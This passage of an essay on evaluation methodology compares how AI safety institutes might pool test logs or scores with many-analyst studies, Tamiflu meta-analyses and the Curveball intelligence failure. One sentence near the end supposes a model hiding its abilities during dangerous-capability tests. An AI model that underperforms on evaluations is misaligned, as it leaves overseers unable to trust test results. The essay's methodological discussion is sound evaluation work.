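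Whether institutes should pay for more readings or more test runs depends on how τ, the variation between analysts, compares with s, the variation between test runs. If the two are equal, as they roughly are in the football study, a single team has an error of 1.41s. Three readings of one log reduce it to 1.15s, and three separate tests reduce it to 0.82s. If τ is three times s, the corresponding errors are 3.16s, 2.00s and 1.83s. In that case, sharing one log would give the institutes most of the benefit and save the cost of two tests.

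Nobody has measured τ for tests of dangerous abilities, but the institutes' language exercise gives a hint. On one set of 400 prompts, human annotators found 80 per cent of a model's answers acceptable, while the AI judge accepted 90 per cent. That 10-point gap is about five times the standard error from chance, which was about 2 points. However, two scorers are too few to estimate τ, and the AI judge was missing half of the bad answers.

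The formula is also optimistic because it leaves out systematic errors that affect every reading, such as those caused by a clumsy prompt in the original test or a lenient AI judge that all the institutes use.

### What happens when analysts count the data more than once

Standard meta-analysis combines studies on the assumption that every estimate comes from new data. If 29 teams analyse the same football records, the method counts those records 29 times. Bartoš and colleagues correct for this by giving each of K estimates a weight of 1/K, so that together they contain no more information about the effect than one dataset. Before weighting, they estimate τ, which measures how much the analysts' results differ, in the usual way, because each team does provide new information about that.

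Bartoš and colleagues reanalysed three earlier projects. The first was the football study. In the second, *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease* (Kowall and colleagues, 2025), 16 teams examined whether people who have never married have more heart disease and strokes than those who live with a partner. In the third, Orben and Przybylski themselves tried thousands of methods to analyse whether using digital technology makes British teenagers less happy. Bartoš and colleagues used 1,667 of these methods. The table gives the likelihood ratios they calculated for or against a link, averaged over a range of possible strengths.

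| Question | Data counted once | Every analysis counted as new data |
|---|---|---|
| Skin tone and red cards | 24 to 1 for a link | More than 1,000 to 1 for a link |
| Marital status and heart disease | 7 to 1 against | About 120,000 to 1 for |
| Technology and well-being | 50 to 1 against | 2.3 × 10⁷⁸ to 1 for |

Double counting exaggerated an already well-supported conclusion in the football study, but it changed the conclusions of the other two studies. The estimated effect on well-being was a tiny −0.01 either way, but counting the data once gave an interval from −0.03 to 0.01, which includes zero, while counting them 1,667 times gave an interval from −0.011 to −0.009, which excludes it.

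Experienced researchers do make this mistake. Gould and colleagues (2025) ran a many-analyst project in ecology and evolutionary biology, where teams also found different effects, and combined the results by standard meta-analysis. Bartoš and colleagues point out that this method gives a valid estimate of how much the analysts differed but probably makes the average effect look more certain than it is.

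Institutes could use the corrected method without exchanging any more logs, since it needs only each team's estimate and standard error. It would be less reliable with three institutes than with thirty. In simulations with real differences between analysts, the corrected standard error was still slightly too small, because a few estimates are not enough to measure τ well.

### Two institutes, one log

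Verdicts given as probabilities carry the same danger. Suppose two institutes read the same log, and both move from a prior of 0.2 that the model is dangerous to a posterior of 0.5. The odds have moved from 1/4 to 1, so each institute has found a likelihood ratio of 4.

A government that hears both reports should still believe 0.5, because there is only one log and both institutes agree about what it is worth. If the government treats the reports as independent evidence, it will calculate

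1/4 × 4 × 4 = 4,

which is a probability of 0.8. With three institutes it would reach 0.94. If all ten members of the network read the log and agreed, it would reach 0.999996, with no more evidence than the first institute had.

If the two institutes had run separate tests that were independent given the truth, 0.8 would have been correct. Either way, both institutes report 0.5, so the government needs to know which logs each one used.

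The second reading has some value because it reduces the chance that the first institute misread the log. But if the first institute was unsure of its reading, it should already have allowed for that by reporting a number closer to 0.2. Confirmation can then justify raising that number to at most the 0.5 that the log supports.

If the institutes read the log differently, they could compromise by using a weighting like the one Bartoš and colleagues use. Suppose the first institute finds a likelihood ratio of 4 and the second finds a ratio of 1, meaning that the log is uninformative. If each reading gets half the weight, the pooled ratio is the product of their square roots, √4 × √1 = 2. Starting from odds of 1/4, the pooled odds are 1/4 × 2 = 1/2, a probability of 0.33. Equal weighting is reasonable only if there is no reason to trust one reading more than the other. Institutes that have the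 log can try to find out which reading is right.

### Were the questions too vague?

Critics of these experiments argue that many teams disagreed because they were answering different questions. Statisticians call the exact quantity an analysis is meant to estimate its estimand. Rohrer, Davey Smith and Munafò (2025) note in *What can be learned when multiple analysts arrive at different estimates* that some teams analysing the football data apparently asked only whether darker-skinned players receive more red cards, while others tried to find out whether referees' bias was the cause. These questions can have different correct answers.

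Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, makes a similar objection to the immigration study. The teams had at least two measures of immigration and six of support for social policy, on subjects as different as housing and pensions, so he thinks it would have been remarkable if the results had not varied. He adds that much of the variation was between results from the same team, and that researchers routinely report this kind of variation.

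In *Reply to Engzell* (Breznau and Rinke, 2023), the organisers confirm that only 11.2 per cent of the variance was between teams. They argue that this was still enough to produce opposite conclusions, and readers usually remember one conclusion from a published study. They concede that nobody yet has the evidence to say whether more precise questions would greatly reduce the disagreement.

Kowall and colleagues' study of marriage is a partial test, because its question was clearer. When the organisers followed people over time and adjusted for each team's chosen list of other factors, the relative risks varied little, from 1.10 to 1.16. But even this fairly clear question left open whether to analyse people at a single point in time or over time, and that choice reversed the answer. People who had never married appeared to have a lower risk in the first kind of analysis and a higher risk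 in the second. Rohrer and colleagues report that the organisers suggested a possible reason, which is that never-married men may be more likely to die after a heart attack, so a survey at one moment would miss them.

In the more recent *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), researchers specified the estimand in advance, yet separate runs of AI analysts on the same data often reached different conclusions about whether the hypothesis was supported. The conclusions still differed after the researchers removed runs that had not followed instructions. This suggests that vague questions only partly explain why analysts disagree. However, the researchers deliberately varied the models and the wording of the instructions, so human analysts with a precise question might disagree less.

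The criticism should worry safety institutes more than it reassures them, because "Could this model help an amateur break into a network?" is at least as vague as the question about referees. If one institute reports how often a model succeeds on average and another reports how often it succeeds at least once in five attempts, they are estimating different quantities. Bartoš and colleagues say that analysts should not combine such results. The institutes would first have to agree on which quantity to estimate, but could still choose their methods separately.

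### Were some of the analyses simply bad?

One team analysing the football data reported an interval of 1.20 to 1.21, and another reported 1.70 to 1.72. Both intervals were far too narrow because neither team had accounted for the same players and referees appearing many times in the records. An institute makes the same mistake if it treats five attempts at one hacking exercise as five separate exercises.

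But bad analysis does not seem to explain most of the spread. Silberzahn and colleagues had experts check each football analysis for seven possible statistical problems, and the ratings were almost unrelated to the size of the estimate. The median odds ratio was 1.31 for teams whose methods their peers had confidence in and 1.28 for the others. The finance study did find less disagreement among better-rated work. In brain research with a different kind of scanner, *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* found that at least 80 per cent of 38 groups agreed on five of seven hypotheses, and that agreement was generally lower on questions where earlier studies gave less guidance. Institutes testing for new dangers will often have little such guidance.

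People who read a log may have a stake in the result. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI analysts with opposing personas reached opposing conclusions from the same data. An AI reviewer found no major methodological errors in 137 of their 160 analyses, and the pass rate did not differ significantly between the two sides. Human reviewers with doctoral-level training also judged analyses on both sides to be sound. The reviewers worked from structured summaries, so they could have missed mistakes in the code. Even so, an institute under political pressure could probably find a respectable analysis that supports the conclusion its government wants, and a partner with the same log might find no error in it.

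The partner could still show how much the verdict depends on that choice. *When AI Analysts Disagree* found that a few decisions produced most of the spread, and that for some hypotheses a single decision produced nearly all of it. If the same is true of a safety test, the institutes could compare their analyses to find that decision, then report the score under each option. A single institute could try several options, and the large variation within teams in the immigration study suggests that this would reveal a good deal. But it would try only the options its own staff thought of. Breznau and colleagues found that many of the decisions separating their teams were so small that the researchers had not noticed making them.

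## Clinical trials: published results against patient records

Medical reviewers have been choosing between summaries and full records for decades. When several trials have tested the same treatment, reviewers combine the results in a meta-analysis. Most use aggregate data, the summary figures in each trial's published article, and take a weighted average of them. Others ask every trial team for its individual participant data, which record each patient's treatment, dates and outcome. They then check the records for errors, apply the same definitions to every trial and recalculate each result before averaging. Using participant data is like AI safety institutes pooling their test logs instead of their scores.

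Patient records take much more work to use than published results. *Individual participant data meta-analysis versus aggregate data meta-analysis* (Van Vogt, Cro and colleagues, 2022) describes a review of skin care for babies that needed a half-time statistician and the equivalent of a full-time project manager for two years, a total of three person-years on top of the usual work of a review. The institutions also had to sign data-sharing agreements, and some trial teams had to trust the reviewers with data they had not yet published.

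Good summaries can be as precise as patient records if both describe the same correct data. But published articles often leave out patients, later deaths or whole outcomes, and some trials never lead to an article.

### Cancer trials with and without the records

Tierney, Fisher and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of aggregate and individual participant data approaches to meta-analysis*, measured how much access to patient records affects a review's results. They took 18 reviews of cancer treatments, covering 238 trials and 37,082 patients, which their research group in London had completed from patient records between 1991 and 2010. For each review, they used the articles available at the time to work out what reviewers without the records would have found.

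They compared hazard ratios for death. A hazard ratio is the death rate among patients on the new treatment divided by the rate in the comparison group, so a ratio below 1 means a lower death rate on the new treatment.

The articles gave a usable hazard ratio for only 127 of the 238 trials. Thirty-three trials were unpublished, and many of the other reports had no survival results or gave them in a form the researchers could not convert to a hazard ratio. For more than half of the 127, the best available method was to read the figures off a printed survival curve. Patient records were available for 196 trials.

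For the 114 trials with both kinds of data, the published hazard ratio was on average 0.95 times the one from the records, a slight bias towards the new treatment. In individual trials, the published figure was typically between 0.67 and 1.36 times the one from the records, so it could be off by about a third in either direction. If a trial's records showed a hazard ratio of 0.90, a modest benefit, the published figure might have been 0.60, a large benefit, or 1.22, a harm.

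Averaging several trials removed much of this error. For whole reviews, the range narrowed to between 0.86 and 1.10, so a true value of 0.90 might have come out as 0.77 to 0.99. The standard errors of the pooled results were also about 30 per cent larger without the patient records.

Published figures for single trials agreed better with the records when they covered more patients and more deaths. The source of the hazard ratio, whether the text, a significance test or a curve, made no clear difference. Tierney and colleagues also left out trials whose published analyses looked unreliable, but this didn't improve the agreement between whole reviews. The reviewers therefore seem to have lost more from what the summaries left out than from their crude form. The totals fit this explanation, since the records covered only 11 per cent more patients than the articles but about 50 per cent more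 deaths, partly because trial teams kept following their patients after publication.

Institutes may gain less new data from logs than trial reviewers gain from patient records. Patient records can be updated after an article is published, for example when a patient dies, but a log doesn't grow after the test ends. Requesting logs would bring in more data only if they included runs that the partner had left out of its score.

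Tierney and colleagues used their results to suggest that reviewers consider collecting patient records when the published hazard ratio is between about 0.80 and 0.90. Even when the articles covered most of the deaths, a pooled hazard ratio could still differ from the one in the records by about 10 per cent in favour of the new treatment or 5 per cent against it. If the published ratio is 0.75, the ratio from the records could be anywhere from 0.71 to 0.83. The treatment works at either end of that range, so the records would not change the decision. If the published ratio is 0.90, the ratio from the records could be anywhere from 0.86, which might be a worthwhile benefit, to 1.00, which is no benefit.

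Institutes could adopt a similar rule and ask for logs when a partner's score is close to the threshold for concern. But the margins of 10 and 5 per cent come from comparing many published results with the records behind them, and the institutes have no similar set of comparisons. Two faults in one test lowered Singapore's score for the Llama model's arithmetic by six points. The cancer margins are also uncertain, because they rest on 18 reviews by one group, which did not write a plan before making the comparison.

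### How often the conclusions match

A broader review from Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes reviews of medical evidence, covered 190 cases in which researchers had combined trials twice, once from patient records and once from summary results (Tudur Smith, Marcucci and colleagues, 2016, *Individual participant data meta-analyses compared with meta-analyses based on aggregate data*). The two methods agreed on whether there was a statistically significant effect in 152 cases, or 80 per cent. In 28 of the other 38, only the records showed a significant effect, and in 10 only the summaries did. The estimates were almost the same on average, although some pairs differed a lot.

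As in the many-analyst studies, the significance threshold can make a small difference look like a contradiction. In one of the 38 cases, both analyses used the same trials and patients. The analysis of patient records gave a hazard ratio of 0.88 (interval 0.78 to 0.99), and the summary analysis gave an odds ratio of 0.84 (interval 0.67 to 1.06). Both suggested a benefit, but only the first interval excluded 1, the value for no effect. A hazard ratio takes account of when each patient died, while an odds ratio is based only on how many had died by a certain date. An institute that reports whether a model completed an attack, but not how long it took, loses the same kind of information.

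Huang, Tang and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing the Overall Result and Interaction in Aggregate Data Meta-Analysis*, matched 204 meta-analyses of patient records with earlier ones that had used summaries to answer the same question. In 187 pairs, or 92 per cent, the effects were in the same direction. In nine of the other 17, the summaries had missed a benefit that appeared in the records, and in eight of those nine the earlier reviewers had not asked the trial teams for missing data. Reviewers who did ask were more likely to agree with the later analysis. They may just have been more careful, but requesting a few specific figures takes much less work than requesting everything.

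The two methods differed far more on whether a treatment worked better for some patients than for others. Analysts with patient records ran 544 tests for such differences, for example by age or other illnesses, and found 44 that were statistically significant. Analysts with summaries ran 68 tests and found three. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, 544 tests would produce about 27 significant results even if no real differences existed, so many of the 44 may be false. An institute that searches a partner's log for patterns faces the same risk and should check its findings on new test runs.

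In the skin-care review, using patient records hardly changed the main result. Babies whose parents used moisturisers or bath products were 1.03 times as likely to develop eczema according to the records, and 1.01 times as likely according to the published figures. Both differences were well within what chance could produce.

The secondary results changed more. Only two trials had published how soon eczema appeared, and together they suggested that skin care cut the rate of new cases by 41 per cent. With the patient records, Van Vogt and colleagues could include nine trials, and the reduction shrank to 14 per cent, with a confidence interval wide enough to include no effect. The records also doubled the number of trials with data on skin infections, from three to six, which strengthened the evidence that moisturisers increase them. One trial's published article had counted serious adverse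 events only for children who had at least two, and did not disclose this.

Trial teams usually plan and report their main result with care, so reviewers who have only the published results, not the patient records, are at the greatest disadvantage when they study something else, such as how often a treatment causes harm. Likewise, an institute's score is probably most reliable for the question the institute set out to answer.

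### Ten Tamiflu trials, eight of them unpublished

Such averages don't cover cases where a single summary that no outsider can check supports a large public decision. Oseltamivir, which the Swiss company Roche sells as Tamiflu, is an antiviral drug for influenza. Governments stockpiled it for a pandemic, and the case for doing so depended heavily on whether it prevented serious complications such as pneumonia, as well as shortening the illness.

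Much of the evidence on complications came from a 2003 analysis by Laurent Kaiser and colleagues. Roche sponsored the analysis, which combined ten trials from the 1990s. According to Rosenfluh's *Medien Moden Medizin*, a Swiss medical column from 2009, Kaiser and colleagues reported that the drug reduced complications by 55 per cent.

A group of Cochrane reviewers had been assessing influenza drugs since 1999, and their review repeated the favourable conclusion about complications. In 2009, during the swine flu pandemic, the Australian and British governments commissioned an update, as the reviewers recount in *Ensuring safe and effective drugs*. That July, Keiji Hayashi, a Japanese paediatrician, sent them a comment. He had noticed that their conclusion rested on Kaiser's analysis rather than their own, according to *Complications* (Cohen, 2009). Only two of Kaiser's ten trials had been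 published. According to *The Story of Influenza Antivirals* (Heneghan and Jefferson, 2023), written by two of the reviewers, the other eight included what looked like the largest trial of the drug ever run.

A health minister who read both Kaiser's paper and the Cochrane review would have seen two expert groups reach the same conclusion, but the second group had only repeated the first. Hayashi could discover this without patient data because the Cochrane reviewers had cited Kaiser's paper. An institute that bases part of its verdict on a partner's verdict likewise needs to say so, so that readers can tell the two verdicts aren't independent.

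The reviewers asked for the data from Kaiser, from one of his co-authors and from the two published trials' lead authors. They could not obtain enough to check the analysis, and in December 2009 they published an update that no longer relied on the analysis. In *Neuraminidase inhibitors* (2009), Doshi, a member of the team, called the public evidence on the drug fragmented and inconsistent. The reviewers had shown only that outsiders could not tell whether the 55 per cent figure was right.

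### What the study reports contained

The reviewers then sought clinical study reports, the detailed accounts of trials that manufacturers write for drug regulators. They did not have the full set for Roche's oseltamivir trials until 2013. In all, they collected 107 reports from the European Medicines Agency, Roche and GlaxoSmithKline, which makes a similar drug called zanamivir. The complete set became public on 9 April 2014, according to the Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine (CEBM) in Oxford, where one of the reviewers worked. It runs to more than 160,000 pages, or about 1,500 per report, according to the James Lind Library, a collection on the history of fair tests in medicine. Study reports contain far more than a journal article does, but they don't give analysts a patient database from which to recalculate the results.

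The resulting Cochrane review, *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014), analysed 46 trials, including 20 of oseltamivir with 9,623 participants. In adults, oseltamivir shortened the time to first relief of symptoms by 16.8 hours, from 7 days to 6.3. It had no significant effect on hospital admissions. It caused nausea in an extra 3.7 per cent of adults and vomiting in an extra 4.6 per cent.

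The reviewers could not settle whether oseltamivir prevented pneumonia. Patients taking it reported one fewer case per 100, but nobody had verified the reported cases. In the five trials that used a more detailed form for diagnosing pneumonia, the effect was not significant. No trial had defined pneumonia, and none of the treatment trials reported whether the drug reduced cases confirmed by X-ray.

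The study reports also revealed problems with how the trials were run, which could not be seen from Kaiser's pooled figure. In 11 oseltamivir studies, the placebo looked different from the drug, so some doctors or patients may have guessed who was getting which. The placebos may also have contained active substances.

### Roche's records, and a more favourable reading

The following January, a second group published an analysis in *The Lancet* that used individual patient data. Roche had supplied the records of all its trials, published and unpublished, according to *Study suggests Tamiflu reduces length of symptoms, complications, and hospital admissions*, a press release from the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine. Joanna Dobson and Stuart Pocock, two statisticians at the school, did the work with colleagues at two American universities.

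Dobson, Whitley and colleagues (2015), in *Oseltamivir treatment for influenza in adults*, analysed nine trials with 4,328 patients. Their main results covered only the patients who turned out to have influenza. In that group, half of the patients on oseltamivir were free of symptoms after 97.5 hours, compared with 122.7 hours for placebo, a difference of 25.2 hours. Fewer patients on oseltamivir than on placebo developed chest complications that needed antibiotics, and fewer went to hospital.

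The table sets the two analyses of adult patients side by side. Differences are per 100 patients.

| | Jefferson and colleagues, 2014 | Dobson and colleagues, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of data | Clinical study reports | Individual patient data |
| Symptom relief, all patients | 16.8 hours sooner | 17.8 hours sooner |
| Symptom relief, infected patients | – | 25.2 hours sooner |
| Chest complications | 1.0 fewer (unverified pneumonia, all patients) | 3.8 fewer (treated with antibiotics, infected patients) |
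| Hospital admissions | No significant difference (all patients) | 1.1 fewer (infected patients) |
| Nausea | 3.7 more | 3.7 more |
| Vomiting | 4.6 more | 4.7 more |

The two groups got similar results when they asked nearly the same question. Their figures for nausea and vomiting are almost identical, and their figures for symptoms in all patients differ by only an hour, although they measured the end of symptoms slightly differently. This agreement is good evidence that neither group made a large calculation error. But the two analyses are not independent evidence about the drug, because both relied on trials that Roche had paid for. If patients in those trials guessed their treatment, both analyses would contain the same bias.

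### Which patients, and which complications

The largest differences come from the choice of patients. Dobson and colleagues had good reason to concentrate on patients with influenza, because the drug is meant to act on that virus. They saw no benefit in patients with other infections, according to the NHS's *Oseltamivir treatment for influenza in adults*, a summary for British health workers. Someone who definitely has influenza would want to know the drug's effect in others who have it.

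But a doctor usually has to prescribe before anyone knows which virus the patient has. As the NHS summary explains, an unusually high share of the trial patients had influenza, and the drug looks worse when fewer of the people taking it have the virus. If only 30 per cent of them have it, the average gain is roughly 0.3 × 25.2 hours, or less than 8 hours, while all of them risk nausea. A government planning to treat everyone with a fever needs this lower figure, whereas a hospital that tests its patients first needs the 25.2 hours.

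Counting only infected patients is also open to a statistical objection. Researchers can confirm influenza in a trial by looking for a fourfold rise in antibodies between two blood samples taken weeks apart, and Jefferson and colleagues found that patients who had taken oseltamivir were less likely to have such a rise. If the drug lowers antibodies, some treated patients who had influenza would be classified as uninfected and left out of the comparison. The remaining groups would no longer be the ones that random assignment had produced, and the error could favour either side, depending on which patients were left out.

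Institutes face a similar choice when a model's tools fail during a test. They can count every attempt or only those in which the tools worked. If the model caused some of the failures by using the tools badly, counting only the attempts with working tools leaves out part of what the institute wanted to measure, though it may seem a fairer way to judge what the model can do.

The groups also counted different complications. Dobson and colleagues counted chest complications for which a doctor prescribed antibiotics more than 48 hours after the patient entered the trial. A prescription is a definite event that can be counted the same way in every trial, but a doctor may prescribe antibiotics because a patient looks ill, so a drug that relieves symptoms could reduce prescriptions without preventing any pneumonia. 2 Minute Medicine, a website that summarises medical research, lists as a limitation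 that the study did not define respiratory complications in advance. Jefferson and colleagues gave more weight to diagnosis and concluded that the trials could not answer the question.

The two groups may disagree less about hospital admissions than their conclusions suggest. The Cochrane review found no significant difference, but its confidence interval was wide enough to include about 0.8 fewer admissions per 100 patients. Dobson and colleagues reported 1.1 fewer per 100, but only among infected patients, and the figure would be smaller if it included everyone.

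The choice of trials may explain a disagreement about psychiatric effects. Dobson and colleagues found none, but they looked only at adults who took the standard dose as a treatment. Jefferson and colleagues drew their evidence from trials in which people took the drug to prevent influenza, and from two treatment trials in which psychiatric events became more common as the dose rose.

### Money and the state of the dispute

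Roche had an obvious interest in the result. The Multiparty Group for Advice on Science, a foundation with an unrestricted grant from Roche, funded the *Lancet* analysis. According to the acknowledgements, as quoted by CEBM (2015), neither Roche nor the foundation had any role in the analysis, interpretation or decision to publish. Roche supplied the data and answered questions about them.

The close match on symptoms and side effects makes it unlikely that this funding distorted the calculations. Whether it influenced which results received the most attention is harder to rule out. Dobson and colleagues published both 25.2 and 17.8 hours, so readers could choose between them, but 25.2 was the main result. As in the many-analyst studies, checking the arithmetic would not reveal this kind of influence.

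By 2016, both sides accepted that oseltamivir shortens influenza in otherwise healthy adults by up to a day, according to *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, but they still disagreed about how. The Cochrane reviewers thought the effect was not specific to influenza, while researchers sponsored by Roche thought the drug acted against the virus. There were no randomised trials of the most serious outcomes to combine. Observational studies, which compare patients who happened to receive the drug with others who did not, consistently suggested that it saved lives among the severely ill. The article therefore recommended treating hospital patients with confirmed influenza and keeping stockpiles for a severe pandemic. The Cochrane reviewers remained unconvinced, and in May 2023 Heneghan and Jefferson subtitled their account of the ten trials "Untrustworthy and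 unreliable".

More access to data narrowed the dispute without ending it. In 2009, no outsider could examine eight of the ten trials. By 2015, the two groups had similar figures for symptoms and side effects, and readers could identify the choices behind most of the remaining differences. This progress took more than five years and a public campaign, and governments had to decide about the drug in the meantime.

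Neither group could use the records to recover anything the trials had not measured. If a doctor in the 1990s wrote "pneumonia" without taking an X-ray, no later reader can check the diagnosis. Institutes are better placed because a log preserves the model's complete answers. If they agree on what counts as dangerous help only after testing, they can still apply the new definition to the old transcripts.

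## Intelligence on Iraq's weapons: several reports from one source

In 2009, Keiji Hayashi could trace the Cochrane reviewers' conclusion about Tamiflu to someone else's analysis because they had cited it. Intelligence agencies often hide where a claim comes from, even from their allies, to protect their informants. Before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, American agencies told their government that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. Investigators who searched the country afterwards found none. Almost all the evidence had come from one man, and many officials who relied on it did not know that.

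### How one man's story became a national estimate

The man, code-named Curveball, was an Iraqi chemical engineer who wanted asylum abroad. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* (2005) describes how his story spread after a foreign intelligence service questioned him. The commission, a presidential panel led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, did not name the country. Leading to War's *How did the U.S. government lead its people to war?*, a timeline that draws on press reports, identifies it as Germany.

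The German service passed its findings to the Defense HUMINT Service, the part of the US Defense Intelligence Agency that gathers information from people. Between January 2000 and September 2001, Defense HUMINT sent other American agencies almost 100 reports of what Curveball had said. He claimed that Iraq had built seven mobile production units and that three had begun making biological agents, according to the Iraq Survey Group (2004), which searched for the weapons after the invasion.

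The Los Angeles Times later reported that officials grew more certain over the next two years, although Curveball's information did not change. In December 2000, analysts wrote that "credible reporting from a single source" suggested Iraq had produced biological agents, but that they could not confirm it. In October 2001, the CIA's weapons analysts concluded that Iraq was still producing at least three biological agents. By September 2002, the CIA's director, George Tenet, was telling senators "we know" that Iraq had a mobile production capability. In early October, the agencies issued a joint National Intelligence Estimate for the government, stating with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. President Bush cited the mobile laboratories in his State of the Union address in January 2003, and Secretary of State Colin Powell used the same evidence at the UN Security Council on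 5 February.

### Repetition mistaken for confirmation

The analysts who wrote the estimate attributed the mobile laboratories to several sources. They had four, including one from the Iraqi National Congress, a group opposed to Saddam Hussein:

| Source | Reports on mobile laboratories | What became of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Curveball | Almost 100 | The CIA judged it fabricated and withdrew it in May 2004 |
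| A second asylum seeker | 1 | He took back his story in October 2003 |
| The Iraqi National Congress source | 1 | Defense HUMINT declared him a fabricator in May 2002 |
| A fourth source | 1 | A foreign service refused to say who had supplied the information |

The US Senate's intelligence committee had already found in July 2004 that the claim rested mainly on Curveball, according to The Vindicator's *Senate report*. Before the war, readers had little chance of noticing this, because the CIA usually didn't indicate whether a series of reports came from one person or several. The president received short daily articles, and the WMD Commission found that a steady stream of them looked like mounting evidence even when they all came from one source.

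Some insiders were misled too. The head of a CIA regional division heard in autumn 2002 that Curveball might be a fabricator. He thought this was "no big deal" because he assumed that other sources supported the claim, and he did not know how much depended on Curveball. Powell relied on Curveball without knowing about the doubts.

An invented example shows why the number of reports mattered little. Suppose a reader thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that an informant is honest and well placed, and a 20 per cent chance that he is a fabricator who would describe laboratories whether or not they existed. He will describe the laboratories if they exist, but if they don't, he will describe them only if he is a fabricator. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1/0.2, or 5. It stays at 5 after 100 reports if a fabricator can keep the story going that long. To raise it, the reader needs evidence from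 another source or a closer look at the informant.

The CIA thought it had independent evidence for Curveball's reports. An internal memorandum from December 2002 noted that some of the buildings he had described existed, that American contractors had reproduced his design and found that it worked, and that several allied services thought him credible. But a CIA officer argued at the time that a fabricator could describe a building he had visited. A working copy would have shown that the design was feasible, but not that Iraq had built it. There may not have been a copy. Aftergood (2006), in *A Postscript on Mobile Iraqi BW Labs*, reports a finding by the arms control expert Milton Leitenberg that nobody had made more than drawings. At least one of the allied services was also receiving reports from Curveball.

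The commission called this last problem circular reporting. If several services unknowingly use the same source and then exchange their conclusions, each seems to confirm the others. The commission thought this partly explained why Western services were nearly unanimous about Iraq. Multiplying their likelihood ratios would have repeated the mistake of counting one log several times, but here nobody could see that the conclusions shared a source.

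After the invasion, troops found two trailers that the CIA described as probable mobile weapons plants. The trailers were supposed to confirm Curveball's account, but Curveball was also used to support the CIA's description of them. When officials showed him photographs, he identified parts similar to those he had described. The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that the trailers were almost certainly built to produce hydrogen.

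### Detailed reports, but no way to examine the source

Even with a correct count of sources, someone would still have had to examine Curveball or his story to expose him as a liar. The Americans had neither direct access to him nor a record of his interviews. The detail in the 100 reports impressed the CIA's analysts, but the reports only summarized interviews that others had conducted. On 24 January 2003, 12 days before Powell's speech, the CIA was still asking for interview transcripts.

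The Germans refused to let American officials question Curveball. They said he would not speak to Americans and spoke no English. One American official met him in May 2000, to check whether he had been exposed to a biological agent or vaccinated against one. The check was inconclusive, but the official noticed that Curveball spoke excellent English and seemed to have a hangover.

Defense HUMINT did not try to establish whether Curveball was truthful. Its staff regarded themselves as a "conduit" and thought the analysts should judge the reports. The analysts could judge only whether his story was consistent and technically plausible. That is apparently all they meant when they called him "credible" in the October estimate, but an ordinary reader would have taken the word to mean reliable. In conclusions reprinted in OnTheIssues' *the Senate Intelligence Committee unanimous report on Iraq*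 (2004), the Senate committee criticised the wider habit of depending on defectors and foreign services without direct access to many of the sources.

Britain's Secret Intelligence Service (SIS) had no direct access to the informant either, and the reports it received contained both the informant's inventions and mistakes others had made in relaying them. *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Butler, Chilcot and colleagues, 2004), quoted by the Iraq Inquiry, a later British investigation, concluded that correctly reported intelligence from the source would not have supported the claim that Iraq had recently made stocks of biological agent. If SIS had had direct access from 2000, and hence correct reporting, Britain would not have had its main evidence for those stocks.

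The allied services also kept their doubts out of their official assessments. In April 2002, one service told the CIA that some of Curveball's behaviour was typical of fabricators, but it officially continued to back his reporting. According to the CIA division chief, a representative of the German service told him over lunch that autumn that Curveball might be inventing his story, and that the service would deny having said so. The division chief said he later raised the problem with Tenet and his deputy, John McLaughlin. McLaughlin did not remember this, and Tenet said he and the division chief had not discussed Curveball. The commission found no evidence that anyone told Powell.

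More access might not have been enough. In 2001, two foreign services pointed out that satellite images showed a wall across the route that the mobile laboratories supposedly used. CIA analysts dismissed this, speculating that Iraq had put up a temporary structure to deceive them. In a memorandum for a senior official, the CIA took "years of fruitless searches" by UN inspectors as a sign that Iraq had hidden the laboratories well. This breaks a basic rule of probability, because if finding a laboratory would have made the claim more probable, a thorough search that found nothing must make it less probable.

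Institutes could make the same mistake with a model they suspect of hiding its abilities. If they treat a high score as proof of danger and a low score as proof of concealment, they cannot learn anything from the test.

The commission blamed strong assumptions about Iraq most. Most analysts thought alike, so giving more of them the same material might have changed little. The case against Curveball became convincing only after investigators in Iraq gathered their own evidence. His supervisors said that he had been fired in 1995, and travel records showed that he was abroad when he claimed to have been working on the laboratories. By January 2004, most analysts were convinced that he had fabricated his reports. The CIA finally questioned him that March, and he could not explain the wall.

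### Why a verdict needs a statement of its provenance

Provenance is the record of where evidence came from and who handled it. In the Curveball case, a reader of the October estimate needed to know that one man had supplied almost all the reports, that no American had questioned him about the laboratories, and that one of the supporting sources was a known fabricator. CIA officers had a serious reason for secrecy, because they feared that Iraq would kill his family if it identified him, but an agency can disclose facts like these, including that two reports share a source, without naming the source.

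The evidence behind conclusions also matters when the conclusions agree. In the same estimate, the CIA and the US Department of Energy both concluded that Iraq was restarting its nuclear weapons programme. The CIA relied on Iraq's purchases of aluminium tubes, which it thought were for enriching uranium, and would not have reached its conclusion without them. The Energy Department, which had more expertise in nuclear technology, thought the tubes were for something else. The department relied partly on a report that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger, which no other agency based its conclusion on. Someone who trusted the department about the tubes and the CIA about Niger would have had little evidence left, but the estimate reported only that "most agencies" agreed.

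The Niger story came from three reports by a foreign intelligence service, one of which gave what was supposedly the exact text of a sales agreement. An Italian journalist gave the documents to the US embassy in Rome in October 2002, but the CIA did not examine them for months. When the International Atomic Energy Agency received copies, its staff immediately recognised them as forgeries. The letterheads and stamps were wrong, and one document mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. A partner with the original record could find the fault quickly, but only if someone examined it.

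An agency that states where its evidence came from should also state how hard it looked. American satellites photographed suspected Iraqi weapons sites much more often from 2001 to 2002. Analysts who did not know how much the photography had increased thought that activity at the sites had increased, but much of the apparent rise may have come from the additional photographs. An institute that finds more dangerous behaviour in a new model than in an old one needs to say whether it gave both the same number of attempts.

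One conclusion can also become hidden evidence for another. Some chemical weapons analysts had begun to doubt that Iraq had much of a programme. Curveball's false reports about biological weapons changed their minds, because they reasoned that a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too. To undo the effect of his reports, the agencies would have needed to know which conclusions had drawn on them.

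### New source descriptions and rules on recalls

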